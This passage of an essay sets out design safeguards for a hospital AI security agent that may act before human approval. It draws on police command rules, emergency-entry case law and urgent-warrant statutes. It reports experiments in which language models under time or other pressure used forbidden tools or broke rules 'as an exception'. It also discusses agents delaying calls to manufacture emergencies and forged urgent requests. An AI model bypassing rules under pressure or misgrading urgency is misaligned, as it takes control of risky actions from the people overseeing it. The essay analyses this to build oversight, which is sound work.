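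By analogy, each sub-agent should have its own identity and only the parent's permissions that it needs. Those permissions should expire no later than the parent's. It should not be able to approve its parent's actions or start more agents unless the plan allows it. Its actions should count towards the parent's caps, because otherwise an agent that may isolate five workstations could start ten sub-agents and isolate fifty.

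When armed officers unexpectedly cross into another force's area, their original authority continues. The strategic commander there must be told as soon as possible and can let the operation continue, take it over or curtail it. If the hospital's agent can affect systems shared with a supplier or another hospital group, each organisation should name someone with the same powers.

### Separating command from investigation and advice

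Nobody investigating an offence may act as strategic or tactical commander of the related firearms operation. The College gives objectivity as the reason, and its guidance adds that early police action may protect the public but reduce the chance of a successful prosecution. An investigator may therefore have a reason to wait that has little to do with immediate safety.

A hospital security analyst who is tracing an intruder has the same conflict. The analyst may want to leave the server connected to see what the intruder does next, or disconnect it early to preserve evidence. The analyst should present the case to the duty manager, who should decide. Similarly, neither the agent that raised the alarm nor any agent it started should approve the response.

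The police rule has an exception for kidnappings. Separating the strategic commander from the senior investigator may not be necessary before the hostage is safe and while preserving life is the priority. A small hospital with two technical staff on at night might need an exception too. It should apply only when nobody could decide otherwise, and the record should show that one person did both jobs.

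Tactical advisers take no part in command or the deployment. They may advise only on tactics they are competent in, and are responsible for the validity of their advice, while the commander is responsible for how it is used. The duty manager probably knows less about medicines than about networks, so the most useful adviser would be an on-call pharmacist who can explain what each ward would lose. A second AI agent could also check the evidence, as the critic in *SENTINEL-RL* does. But a copy of the model that raised the alarm is likely to share its blind spots, so its agreement should count for less than that of a person or a different system.

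### Deputies, handovers and training

The tactical commander must be able to contact the strategic commander. A strategic or tactical commander who is about to lose communications, perhaps because they are changing location, should ensure that another commander can take over temporarily. The record of a handover should include the time and confirmation that the new commander understands the situation and the decisions made so far. A strategic or tactical commander who is not yet ready to take over may still be able to ratify decisions by the officers in initial command.

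The hospital needs a deputy with full authority for each role, and the system should ring the role-holder and the deputy at the same time. In the earlier example, review was worthwhile if it took no more than about 6.4 minutes. If the system rang the duty manager for two minutes and then the deputy for two more, a deputy who answered at the last moment would have only about 2.4 minutes to decide. Whoever answers first takes command, and the system tells the other, so that the agent doesn't receive orders from both.

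Commanders also have to stay competent. They take refresher training every year, and their force must re-accredit them at least every five years. Before commanding an operation, they must have observed every tactic they may authorise. Forces judge their continued competence by documented performance criteria as well as the number of operations they have commanded. If a commander has had too few operations, the force can use an exercise to assess them.

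The requirement to observe tactics would be especially valuable in a hospital. A duty manager who has watched a ward work from paper during a rehearsal will understand far better how a disconnection disrupts care. Real disconnections should be rare, so most of the manager's practice will have to come from exercises.

Annual review of an agent's standing authority may be too infrequent, because the agent's model, its tools and the network can all change within a month. The hospital should review the authority after a significant change to any of these, and at least once a year.

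### Stockwell, 2005

On 22 July 2005, police officers killed Jean Charles de Menezes at Stockwell underground station in London. Two weeks earlier, suicide bombers had killed 52 people on the city's transport network, and four more attacks had failed the day before. *Stockwell One* (2007), the investigation report by the Independent Police Complaints Commission (IPCC), describes what happened. Surveillance officers followed de Menezes from his block of flats at 9:33, mistakenly believing he was a suspect in one of the failed attacks. He was unarmed and travelling to work. Shortly after 10:06, two firearms officers shot him on a train. They said they had believed he was a suicide bomber.

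Extracts from the police log in The Register (2007) show how the orders changed in the last two minutes. At 10:04 the commander ordered officers to challenge the man before he went down to the trains, but not to stop him without the firearms unit, which had not yet arrived. Another entry for 10:04 was "Stop him". One entry for 10:05 assigned the task to Special Branch, whose officers were carrying out the surveillance. Another assigned it to the firearms unit, with an instruction that surveillance officers should not interfere.

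The word "stop" was ambiguous. According to The Register, the firearms officers claimed they understood it as an order to shoot to kill. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that prosecutors told the family a misunderstanding had kept the order to arrest de Menezes from being "made explicit" to the firearms team.

The command structure was also unclear. In its recommendations, the IPCC's *Stockwell 1* (2007) acknowledged that the commander had made clear she was in charge of all aspects of the firearms operation, but still saw potential for confusion between the strategic commander, the tactical commander and a further post, the Designated Senior Officer.

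Better orders would not have corrected the misidentification of de Menezes, but he might have survived it if the firearms officers had clearly understood that they were to arrest him. The current guidance partly addresses this problem with its fixed phrases for authorising a shot. The College of Policing's *Armed deployment* (2013) also recommends agreed procedures for communicating any decision to defer, abort or start a time-critical tactic.

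An instruction to an agent can be just as ambiguous. "Isolate the prescribing server" could mean restricting it to ward terminals or cutting it off completely. The duty manager should therefore choose from a short list of defined actions, and each approval should include the target, the acting agent and an expiry time. A new order should explicitly cancel the previous one. If the agent receives conflicting orders, it should do nothing beyond an approved holding action until the manager resolves the conflict.

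### The death of Anthony Grainger, 2012

The operation in which Anthony Grainger died was planned. The Anthony Grainger Inquiry's *Report into the Death of Anthony Grainger* (2019) traces it to an investigation of suspected organised criminals that Greater Manchester Police began in October 2011. By 2 March 2012, the senior investigator had concluded that Grainger and two other men were planning an armed robbery in Culcheth. The next evening, Grainger and two companions were sitting in a stolen car in a car park there when firearms commanders decided to arrest them. During the arrest, an officer fired one round through the windscreen and killed Grainger. The police found no weapons at the scene or in the men's homes.

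The inquiry's chairman, Judge Thomas Teague, concluded that many wrong decisions had led to the death and that the force was to blame. He found the shooting itself legally justified, according to BBC News' *Anthony Grainger shooting*, but said senior officers had failed to authorise, plan or conduct the operation in a way that minimised recourse to lethal force. The Gazette reported that commanders had given the firearms officers inaccurate briefings, which exaggerated the risk Grainger posed. After an earlier investigation, the IPCC had described some of the planning as "formulaic" and thought it suggested that the choice of tactics was predetermined.

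At Stockwell, officers had minutes to act, but here commanders had time to prepare, and the preparation was flawed. Time to deliberate helps little if everyone in the chain relies on the same wrong information. An officer can make a legally justifiable decision based on a briefing that distorted the danger.

An approval chain for agents has the same weakness if the agent writes the summary that each approver reads, because adding another approver then does little to catch an error in it. Under the College's guidance on briefings, commanders with only incomplete information to share may need to explain whether it is fact or assumption, how reliable it is and whether it is up to date. An approval request could mark each claim in the same way and link to the original logs, so that the duty manager or an adviser can check the most important claims.

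After the inquiry, the IOPC's *National learning recommendation accepted following fatal shooting of Anthony Grainger* said that a commander who learns that earlier information may distort an officer's view of the threat should take steps to deal with this and consider whether the officer should take any further part. *Armed deployment* now includes a similar instruction. The problem should be easier to fix with an agent, because the hospital can start a new copy that has only current, verified information, while an officer can't forget a briefing. But the new copy may make the same mistake if it reads the old one's stored notes.

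### Where the comparison with police officers fails

The police can let officers deploy themselves partly because those officers are few and carefully chosen. The Home Office counted 5,753 operational armed officers in England and Wales on 31 March 2025, 3.9% of all police officers. The College suggests that forces look for qualities such as a calm temperament and good decision-making under pressure. Armed officers must report anything that may impair their fitness for the role, and the force must then withhold their weapons until it has fully investigated.

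Agents are easy to copy, and the copies share their faults. One officer may misjudge a situation that a colleague would read correctly, but if an agent mistakes a backup for ransomware, every copy will probably make the same mistake wherever that backup runs. Testing one copy therefore reveals something about all of them, an advantage over testing officers one at a time, but a fault the tests miss can affect the whole hospital group at once.

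A team that deploys itself can act in only one place at a time, and the control room may hear of it before much else has happened. But an agent with broad permissions could disconnect every server in the group before anyone alerted the duty manager. Caps on an agent's actions should therefore limit their speed as well as their number, and software outside the agent should enforce these caps.

Armed officers are also personally accountable for what they do, including any decision not to use force. When a commander authorises a shot, the commander is accountable for the authorisation and the officer for their response to it. An agent can't go to prison or lose its career, so it isn't obvious who should take on the officer's share of accountability when an agent acts. The hospital should assign that share to a named person, ideally the manager who granted the agent's authority, and let that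 person withdraw the authority.

The two deaths suggest that personal liability is less certain in practice than in the guidance. Prosecutors charged no individual officer over either death. After Stockwell, a jury convicted the office of the Metropolitan Police Commissioner under health and safety law, and added that the commander bore no personal culpability. It is hard to know how much the prospect of prosecution changes what an officer does in an emergency. An organisation can still be liable for harm its agent causes, so it still has at least that incentive to prepare well.

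The case for letting an agent act alone is also narrower because the agent has no life of its own to defend. Officers may deploy without authority to protect themselves as well as the public, and they may have to decide while someone is threatening their lives. Only danger to patients, staff and the systems they depend on can justify the hospital's agent acting before anyone answers.

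## Establishing that an emergency is real

The hospital needs a way to check that a danger is real before its agent acts without an answer, and it should write that test down in advance. The test must specify what kind of danger counts, how close it must be, what evidence the agent needs, who judges that evidence, and why the ordinary route would be too slow.

American courts have spent decades on a similar problem. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a judge to grant a warrant before they enter a home. This is the law's deliberative route. The law also has an urgent route for some emergencies, which lets police enter without a warrant and justify the entry to a court later.

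### How sure the police must be

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Case v. Montana* (2026) arose from a phone call in which William Case told his former girlfriend he was going to kill himself. She heard a click, like someone cocking a gun. When she said she would call the police, he said he would shoot them too. Then she heard a pop, followed by silence. She called 911 and drove to his house.

Three officers met her there. They knew that Case had threatened suicide before, and that he had once seemed to be trying to make the police shoot him. They asked their chief to come, and meanwhile circled the house, knocked on the doors and shouted through an open window. Nobody answered. By torchlight they saw empty beer cans, an empty holster and a notepad with writing on it. About 40 minutes after arriving, they went in with long-barrelled guns and a ballistic shield. Case was hiding in a bedroom closet.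 He threw back the curtain while holding a dark object that looked like a gun, and an officer shot him in the abdomen. He recovered, and a jury convicted him of assaulting a police officer.

Case argued that the court should have excluded the evidence from the entry because the police had no warrant. Montana's highest court had upheld the entry on the ground that specific facts would lead an experienced officer to suspect that someone inside needed help. The US Supreme Court thought this too close to "reasonable suspicion", the standard for briefly stopping someone in the street. Case wanted "probable cause", the standard for a criminal search, but the Court unanimously rejected that too, because probable cause takes its meaning from criminal investigations, where judges assess the likelihood of finding evidence or contraband. It kept the wording of *Brigham City v. Stuart* (2006), under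 which officers may enter if they have an "objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or about to be. The Court found that these officers had such a basis, so the conviction stood.

The Court did not put a number on this standard or rank it against probable cause. The word "objectively" is probably the most useful part for a hospital. A court asks whether the facts known at the time would support the belief, so an officer's sincerity is not enough. For an agent, the host program therefore has to record the evidence as it stood when the agent acted. The hospital can also count how often alarms that met its test turned out to be wrong, which courts can't easily do.

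Case argued that if the officers had really thought he was bleeding to death, they would not have waited 40 minutes, and that their delay showed they expected their own entry to start a shoot-out. The Court replied that the risk of a confrontation was one circumstance among many, and was partly why the officers took time to call their chief and prepare protection. That seems right, since people can pause to prepare during a real emergency. But the opinion does not address whether anyone could have obtained a warrant in those 40 minutes. The hospital should be stricter, because a duty manager can decide about the prescribing server in far less time.

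Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but warned that entering a house can make things worse for a person in a mental-health crisis. She cited research that people with serious mental-health conditions are seven times more likely than others to die in encounters with the police. Officers could sometimes phone the person, involve family or bring in a negotiator first. The hospital's test should likewise cover both whether there is an intruder and whether disconnecting the server would leave patients safer than the alternatives would.

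### A duty to protect is not an emergency

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Caniglia v. Strom* (2021) also began with a possibly suicidal man. During an argument, Edward Caniglia put a handgun on the dining table and asked his wife to shoot him. She spent the night at a hotel, could not reach him the next morning, and asked the police to check on him. They found him on his porch. He agreed to go to hospital for a psychiatric evaluation, allegedly after the officers promised not to take his guns. After the ambulance left, the officers entered his home and took two guns.

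A lower court approved this as "community caretaking", a phrase from an old case about the many jobs police do besides investigating crime, such as helping stranded drivers. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It held that the existence of such tasks is "not an open-ended license to perform them anywhere". The officers had never defended their entry as a response to an emergency, which would have been hard because the man they were worried about was no longer in the house.

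Everything a security agent does is caretaking, so an emergency power that covered any step "to protect patients and their data" would cover all of its work. The test should instead name an event, such as an intruder gaining control of an administrator's account that can reach the prescribing server. The danger must also still exist when the agent acts. If a technician disabled the stolen account a minute ago, the emergency is over, as it was for the officers once the ambulance had gone.

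### Whether there was time to ask

Justice Samuel Alito noted in a separate opinion in *Caniglia* that circumstances are exigent, or urgent enough to excuse a warrant, only when there is not enough time to get one. According to SCOTUSblog's *Missouri v. McNeely*, the Court had held in 2013 that police cannot treat every drunk-driving arrest as an emergency and test the driver's blood without a warrant, even though the alcohol they need as evidence disappears from the blood with every minute.

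By the time of the judgment, warrants had become quicker to get. According to an extract from it in Case Clips (2013), a digest from Indiana's courts, well over half the states let police apply remotely, by phone, email or video, and some jurisdictions used standard forms for drunk-driving cases. The Court added that these methods do not remove all delay.

When approval gets faster, fewer situations count as real emergencies. If a hospital cuts its duty manager's decision time from fifteen minutes to three, some intrusions that once left no time to ask can go through expedited approval. A fixed list of "emergency" events would not reflect this change, so the test should compare the time left to act with the time it currently takes to get an answer.

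Sometimes no ordinary way to get approval exists. Alito discussed an elderly woman who fails to turn up for dinner at six and does not answer her phone by eight. The police may want to check that she hasn't fallen, but courts do not usually grant warrants for checking on someone's health. He suggested that states might create a procedure for it. A hospital has the same gap if nobody on the night shift is authorised to approve a disconnection. Every serious intrusion at night would then qualify as an emergency. The hospital should give someone the authority to approve disconnections at night rather than expand the agent's authority.

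For the prescribing server, the test might allow the agent to act before a person approves only if all of these hold:

1. An intruder controls an account or machine that can reach the server.
2. The intruder could get there before the duty manager or the deputy is likely to decide.
3. Two monitoring systems that draw on different data both show the intrusion, and the maintenance calendar lists no work that would explain it.
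4. Restricting the server to ward terminals would not be enough.
5. The host program has rung the manager and the deputy, and neither has answered within the time limit.

The host program should check the conditions, because the agent is the one asking for permission. The second condition will be the hardest to get right, because nobody can observe an intruder's plans. The program would have to use a cruder measure, such as the number of machines between the intruder and the server.

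A list like this is also more rigid than the law, which lets officers and judges weigh everything they know. Some real emergencies will not meet its criteria, and in those cases the agent can only restrict the server and keep ringing. That seems acceptable for now, because a checklist is much easier to inspect and correct than a model's overall impression.

### Emergencies of the agent's own making

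Police in Lexington, Kentucky, followed a suspected drug dealer into an apartment building and lost sight of him. They smelled marijuana outside one door, banged on it and shouted that they were police. They heard people moving inside, thought the occupants were destroying evidence, and kicked the door in. The suspect was in the apartment opposite, but the officers found drugs in this one too. Kentucky's highest court ruled the entry unlawful because the officers should have foreseen that knocking would prompt the occupants to destroy evidence.

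The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. King* (2011) reversed that ruling by eight votes to one. Police may rely on an emergency they created through lawful conduct, such as knocking on a door, but not one they created by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to. The Court rejected lower courts' broader tests, so it does not matter whether the officers acted in bad faith, could foresee the result, already had enough evidence to seek a warrant, or departed from good practice. *Kentucky v. King and the Officer-Created Exigency Doctrine* (2011), a post on the NC Criminal Law blog the next day, concluded that the decision "eviscerates" the rule against police-created emergencies.

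Suppose the hospital's agent notices at 2:00 that someone is using a stolen password. It keeps investigating alone and rings the duty manager at 2:12, when the intruder is two minutes from the server. The manager needs three minutes to decide, so there is no longer time to ask, though there was plenty at 2:00. Under the rule in *King*, the agent would keep its emergency power, because it had permission to investigate and the Court refused to fault police for not seeking a warrant as soon as they could.

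The Court had sensible reasons for this, but they are weaker for software. It wanted an objective test that did not depend on an officer's motives. An agent's log records what evidence the agent had at each moment, so nobody needs to guess at motives. Police may also have good reason to gather more evidence before they go to a judge, but an agent can ring the manager while it gathers more evidence. Finally, the Court worried about unpredictable rules for people making split-second decisions, whereas a program can follow an exact time limit.

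Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the only dissenter on the U.S. Supreme Court, offers a better model for the hospital. She would have required that the urgency already exist when the police arrived, rather than result from what they did next. She also agreed with the Kentucky court that officers could have stood guard at the apartment while others applied for a warrant, which is in effect a holding action.

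The hospital could start a clock when the agent's records first give it "reason to suppose" that there is an intruder, the same low threshold at which the agent may begin an emergency response. The host program would ring the manager at that moment, so the agent could not delay the call. If a fault delays it anyway, the program should still apply the emergency test to the facts as they stand. A court can exclude evidence after an unlawful entry, but if the hospital refused to disconnect the server at 2:12, patients would suffer for the agent's mistake. Managers should suspend the agent's emergency authority afterwards until they know why it waited.

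An agent may also provoke an emergency by taking a permitted step. For example, isolating a workstation can alert an intruder, who then hurries towards the server. The approach in *King* works well here, since barring the agent from responding would discourage useful early action. It also works when the step was forbidden. If the agent let the intruder through by changing a firewall setting without permission, its judgement is already in doubt, so it should immediately lose its emergency authority and leave the decision to a person or a separate system.

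### Agents under time pressure

An agent may continue its task, without scheming to cause a delay, and then treat the lack of time as a reason to skip a rule. Two experiments suggest that language models do this readily.

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models a job and two tools that could each complete it. One tool was safe. The other was dangerous, and the instructions forbade its use and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always failed, with an error message citing a fault elsewhere in the system. The models then received up to 12 messages of rising pressure from increasingly senior people. In the time-pressure runs, the deadline shrank from more than six months to less than an hour. Other runs used pressures such as financial loss or a threat to replace the agent. The benchmark covered 5,874 combinations of scenario and pressure in cybersecurity,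 biology, chemistry and self-replication by AI systems.

The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool. In the last column, the tool had a harmless-sounding name but the same function and warning.

| Model | No pressure | Pressure | Pressure, harmless name |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
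| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

All six kinds of pressure, including time, increased use of the forbidden tool. The size of the increase is harder to interpret because a run under pressure could last 156 turns, against 12 without it, which gave the models many more chances to give up on a tool that never worked. But some models switched to the forbidden tool straight after a pressure message in over 90% of the cases where they misbehaved, which suggests that the messages had an effect. Newer models have since replaced these and may do better.

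Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, set tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a rule. In one, a traveller had to reach Tokyo by nine in the morning, the rules banned flights, and the fastest train would arrive five hours late. After checking the trains, the agent decided to book a flight "as an exception", citing the urgency. Without the urgent wording, the agent refused when it found no suitable train.

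Across their tests, GPT-4o complied with 71% of the applicable constraints under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its rate of reaching the goal rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance fell from 69% to 47%, and it also reached its goal less often, so breaking rules did not always help a model reach its goal. Asking GPT-4o to criticise its own plan before acting did not improve its compliance, which was 53% under pressure. A hospital should not expect much from asking its agent to check whether a case is really urgent.

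Jiang and Tang also tried hiding the urgent messages and tool failures from the part of the system that made plans. Under pressure, this raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's compliance from 47% to 56%, but GPT-4o's by less than two percentage points. This separation is worth adding where the design allows it, but it does not replace withholding the credential until the host program has checked that the emergency test is met.

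Developers try to shape this behaviour in training. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values and conduct it intends for them. Better training may well reduce the problem, but the models did not seem to lack knowledge of the rules. When Sehwag and colleagues asked directly, the models answered more than 99% of the time that the dangerous tool was off limits.

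### What a claim of urgency is worth

An agent's claim that a situation is urgent is weak evidence, mainly because the agent might make the claim even when the situation is not urgent. It may have misread the logs or be looking for a way to finish its task, or an attacker may be feeding it instructions. Labelling a request urgent when it does not meet the test for urgency is called misgrading, and an honest agent can do it as easily as a compromised one.

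An agent's judgement that an alarm is urgent can be weak evidence that the emergency is real. In an invented example, one in four intrusion alarms is false, and the agent labels 95% of the real intrusions urgent, but also 60% of the false alarms. Real intrusions start out three times as common as false alarms, and the urgent label multiplies that ratio by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. The chance that the alarm is false falls only from 25% to about 17%.

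Suppose the hospital has planted a decoy administrator account that staff have no reason to use. Someone tries to log in to it in 70% of real intrusions and 5% of false alarms. A login attempt therefore multiplies the ratio by 14, and the chance of error drops to about 2%. In the earlier example, a fifteen-minute review was worth waiting for when that chance was above roughly 10%, so a login attempt, unlike the agent's label, would change the decision.

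Other signals might come from a network sensor that the agent cannot alter, or from a ward reporting that prescriptions have changed by themselves. The multiplication only works if the signals are independent. Two alerts that rely on the same server log count as one piece of evidence, and if an intruder has edited the log, both will be wrong. The hospital should also look for innocent explanations, which is why the test includes the maintenance calendar. The calendar would have shown the approved data migration in *SecODD*'s example of a false ransomware alarm.

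### Urgent requests from outside

In *Case v. Montana*, a phone call prompted the officers to investigate, but they did not rely on it alone when deciding to enter. They spoke to the caller in person and compared her account with what they knew of Case. They also saw the holster and the notepad where her account suggested they might be, which helped give them a reason to enter.

Without that second step, technology companies have given user data to criminals. US law allows companies to give such data to the authorities without a court order if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Criminals began to send forged emergency requests, often from police email accounts they had broken into. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses in response to such forgeries in 2021. In 2024 the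 FBI warned companies that criminals were making requests look urgent so that companies would cut short their usual checks. It advised them to look for doctored signatures and logos, and to check that the legal codes in a request fitted the agency that had supposedly sent it.

Those checks help against careless forgers. They do less against someone who controls a real police account and has copied a real request, so the company also needs to call the agency on a number it already has. The call delays a genuine emergency request by only a few minutes.

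The hospital's agent could receive an email, apparently from a national security agency or a software supplier, telling it to disconnect the prescribing server immediately. The agent should respond by collecting logs and ringing the duty manager, but the host program should not count the email as one of the two signs of intrusion. Some genuine warnings will concern a flaw that the hospital's sensors can't detect. The manager can confirm those by phone and approve the disconnection. This takes time, but it prevents an unverified email from disrupting the wards.

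The same caution applies to requests to undo a protective step. An intruder who has lost access to the server could pose as a ward doctor and write that a patient will die unless the agent reconnects the server. A real doctor might send the same message, so the agent can't tell from the text who wrote it. It should pass the request to the manager at once, and the manager should ring the ward.

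## Acting before full approval: limits, deadlines and reversal

Once the host program finds that all five conditions of the emergency test hold, the hospital's agent has provisional authority to disconnect the prescribing server. That authority needs limits of its own, since the alarm may still be false, and a disconnection that was right at three in the morning may be wrong by four. Before granting it, the hospital has to settle seven points:

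- the trigger, which is the emergency test
- the minimum approver, meaning the most junior person who may permit the action when nobody senior answers
- the scope, in this case one command against one server
- the expiry time, when the permission ends without anyone having to do anything
- the notice, meaning who hears of the action and how soon
- the deadline for ratification, and the person who must decide by then
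- the consequences of refusal, both for the action and for anything the agent obtained through it

Legislators have settled similar questions for officials who act before a judge or regulator can consider the matter. Their rules differ most on what happens if the judge or regulator never decides.

### Urgent warrants in the UK

The UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* controls, among other things, when the authorities may intercept private communications. Normally a minister decides to issue an interception warrant, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or retired senior judge, must approve the decision first. Under section 24, *Approval of warrants issued in urgent cases*, the order changes:

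1. The minister considers that there is an urgent need and issues the warrant without a judge's approval. Interception can begin.
2. The minister informs a Judicial Commissioner.
3. The Commissioner decides whether to approve the warrant, and notifies the minister, by the end of the third working day after the day of issue.
4. If the Commissioner approves, the warrant continues.
5. If the Commissioner refuses, the warrant ends and nobody may renew it. Whoever was carrying it out must stop anything in progress as soon as possible, so far as is reasonably practicable.

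A separate section, *Duration of warrants*, ends every urgent warrant after the fifth working day unless someone has renewed it, even if a judge approved it. An ordinary warrant lasts six months. The five-day limit matters because section 24 requires the judge to decide by the third day but doesn't end the warrant if the judge fails to. A hospital could likewise set a deadline for the duty manager to decide and an expiry time that software enforces whether or not the manager acts.

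The hospital's deadline should run continuously, though, rather than in working days, because wards give drugs at weekends. Counting in working days lets a warrant issued on a Friday evening run until the end of Wednesday without a judge's decision, and one issued on the day before Good Friday run until the following Thursday. During the committee debate on *Duration of warrants* (2016), Keir Starmer, then an opposition spokesman, proposed replacing the five working days with 48 hours or 24 hours, but the Act kept five working days.

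After a refusal, the Commissioner may order the destruction of material obtained under the warrant, or set conditions on keeping or using it. The Commissioner must first consider any comments from the minister or the person who carried out the warrant. The minister can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who heads the Judicial Commissioners, to review this decision, but can't use the ordinary procedure for challenging the refusal itself in urgent cases.

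The person whose calls the authorities intercepted gets no such hearing, presumably because the interception is secret. The hospital has no similar reason to exclude the wards from the hearing. It needs the same choice between destroying and restricting material, since its agent may have copied staff emails or patient records while tracing the intruder. Whatever the manager decides about those copies, the hospital must keep the record of what the agent did so that the action can be examined later.

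A refusal does not make earlier interception unlawful. The same applies to anything that happened before staff could stop it, or that they could not practicably stop. This seems right on practical grounds, because people who rely on a valid permission would hesitate in real emergencies if a later refusal could turn their work into an offence. An act that was unlawful for some other reason remains unlawful. In the hospital, a refusal should not by itself count as misconduct by the engineer who set up the disconnection, but anyone who had falsified a sensor reading to satisfy the emergency test would still be accountable for it.

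Equipment interference includes hacking into phones and computers. If a judge refuses a warrant for it, section 110 of the Act also lets the judge authorise further interference to stop what is already running. For example, removing monitoring software from a phone may require hacking into it again. The hospital's agent would face the same difficulty if a refusal cancelled the only credential that could reconnect the server.

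### When the three days became nine

In March 2020 the government made the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* because coronavirus had left too few judges available. For warrants issued after the regulations came into force on 27 March, the deadline for a decision moved from the third working day to the ninth, and the expiry moved from the fifth to the twelfth. The regulations lapsed at the end of 26 March 2021. The government's legislation website still shows "third" and "ninth" side by side in section 24, which could mislead a reader, but shows only "third" in section 109, the equivalent for equipment interference.

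*Time limits in relation to urgent warrants etc under Investigatory Powers Act*, a section of the Coronavirus Act 2020, also limited the power to extend the deadline. A minister could use the power only after the Investigatory Powers Commissioner had given notice that the judges' reduced capacity made it necessary. The deadline could not be later than the twelfth working day, any change had to end after 12 months, and either House of Parliament could annul the change.

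The regulations also let the Commissioner appoint temporary judges quickly, for terms of up to six months each and 12 months in total. A hospital short of managers would do better to add reviewers than to extend the deadline, because every extra minute of a mistaken disconnection affects all its wards. If it can't find more reviewers, it should narrow what the agent may do alone.

### Surveillance, facial recognition and nuclear plants

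The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) comes closer to provisional authority in the strict sense. The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* allows the Attorney General to authorise emergency electronic surveillance before a court has approved it. Urgency alone is not enough, because the Attorney General must reasonably determine both that the surveillance cannot wait for a court order and that the facts would justify one. The Attorney General must also inform a judge at the time, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days. Without an order, the surveillance must stop once it has produced the information sought, once the judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first.

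If no order follows, the government can't use the results as evidence in any proceeding. It also can't use or disclose information about "United States persons", a category that includes citizens, without their consent, unless the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves. The Attorney General also assesses whether officials keep to these restrictions, despite having authorised the surveillance. In the hospital, someone other than the manager responsible for the agent should assess compliance.

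The European Union's AI Act generally requires a judge or an independent authority to approve each police use of live facial recognition in public places. In an urgent case, Article 5 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets police start before approval if they request authorisation without undue delay and within 24 hours. If the authority rejects the request, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. The exception exists only where a member state's law provides for it, and national law may be stricter. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, so anyone relying on the exception needs the consolidated text.

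Article 5 applies the 24-hour limit to the request and sets no deadline for the authority's answer, so an unapproved use could continue while a slow authority decides, unless national law prevents it. If a hospital copied this rule, its agent would meet the deadline by calling the duty manager, even if the manager never answered.

Other parts of the exception are worth copying. The European Commission's *Recital 35*, an explanatory passage of the Act, limits the exception to cases where getting authorisation first is "effectively and objectively impossible", and requires police to explain why they could not ask sooner. The hospital's notice should similarly state when the agent first had "reason to suppose" there was an intruder, which would show whether the agent's own delay caused the emergency. Article 5 also lets police postpone registering the system in an EU database, but makes no such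 allowance for assessing its effects on fundamental rights. Likewise, an emergency should never excuse the hospital from having an approved plan.

American nuclear plants operate under licences and detailed technical specifications. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed an emergency exception, its regulations allowed no departure from these "under any circumstances", even where compliance could prevent a step needed to protect the public. The present rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets a plant take reasonable action that breaks a licence condition if public health and safety immediately require it and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator, at minimum, must approve the action beforehand.

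The NRC's draft notice *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that this sets the lowest permissible rank. If more senior staff are available, the decision passes to them, and they need neither an operator's licence nor the senior operator's agreement. A plant may choose to require both signatures.

The eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the plant to tell the NRC within one hour of departing from its technical specifications in this way. While the event continues, the plant must also report worsening conditions, whether its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour that staff don't understand. The NRC does not ratify the action, so this is expedited approval followed by notice. *Facility licensee requirements*, part of a newer set of licensing rules for reactors, contains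 the same emergency exception. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion (NOEDs) for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* describes a separate procedure for avoiding a needless shutdown.

| Rule | Who approves first | Later check and deadline | If refused | If nobody decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK urgent interception warrant | Minister | Judge decides by the third working day | Warrant ends; judge may have material destroyed or restricted | Warrant expires after the fifth working day |
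| US emergency surveillance under FISA | Attorney General | Application to a judge within 7 days | Surveillance ends; strict limits on using the results | Surveillance ends after 7 days |
| EU live facial recognition | Police | Request to a judge or independent authority within 24 hours | Use stops at once; police delete data and results | Article 5 sets no end |
| US nuclear emergency | Senior operator or someone above them | Notice to the regulator within one hour | No ratification to refuse | The action stands |

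Under all four rules, a person decides to act in the particular case before the action begins. None of the rules is a full precedent for the hospital's agent, which would act because nobody had answered. People would have approved its plan in advance, but they could not have seen the actual incident.

The hospital can reduce this gap by setting a minimum approver, as the nuclear rule does. A security engineer on shift is junior to the duty manager but is awake and can read the evidence. If the manager and deputy don't answer, the engineer should be able to approve the disconnection, and the agent should act alone only when the engineer is also unavailable. The limits on such an action should be set in minutes rather than the days that judges get.

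### Building the limits into software

In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, software outside the agent evaluates each request and returns a decision and a set of obligations, such as notifying someone or writing an audit record. A permission to disconnect the server could carry four obligations: call the approvers, start the countdown, save the evidence and schedule the reversal. The host program would carry these out, so the agent could not forget them or talk itself out of them.

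The permission would be a credential that works for one command against one server and expires after two minutes. Its expiry does not reconnect the server, because the firewall rule stays in place until it is removed. The host program therefore has to schedule the rule's removal before it releases the credential. Juniper's routers offer this kind of automatic reversal with a command that applies a change and restores the old settings unless an engineer confirms the change within a set time.

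The agent must be unable to extend the deadline. It must not get a second disconnection by raising the same alarm again after a refusal, just as a refused UK warrant cannot be renewed. It should give any new evidence to the manager, who is by then on the phone. A second disconnection would fail the emergency test anyway, because the test requires that nobody has answered.

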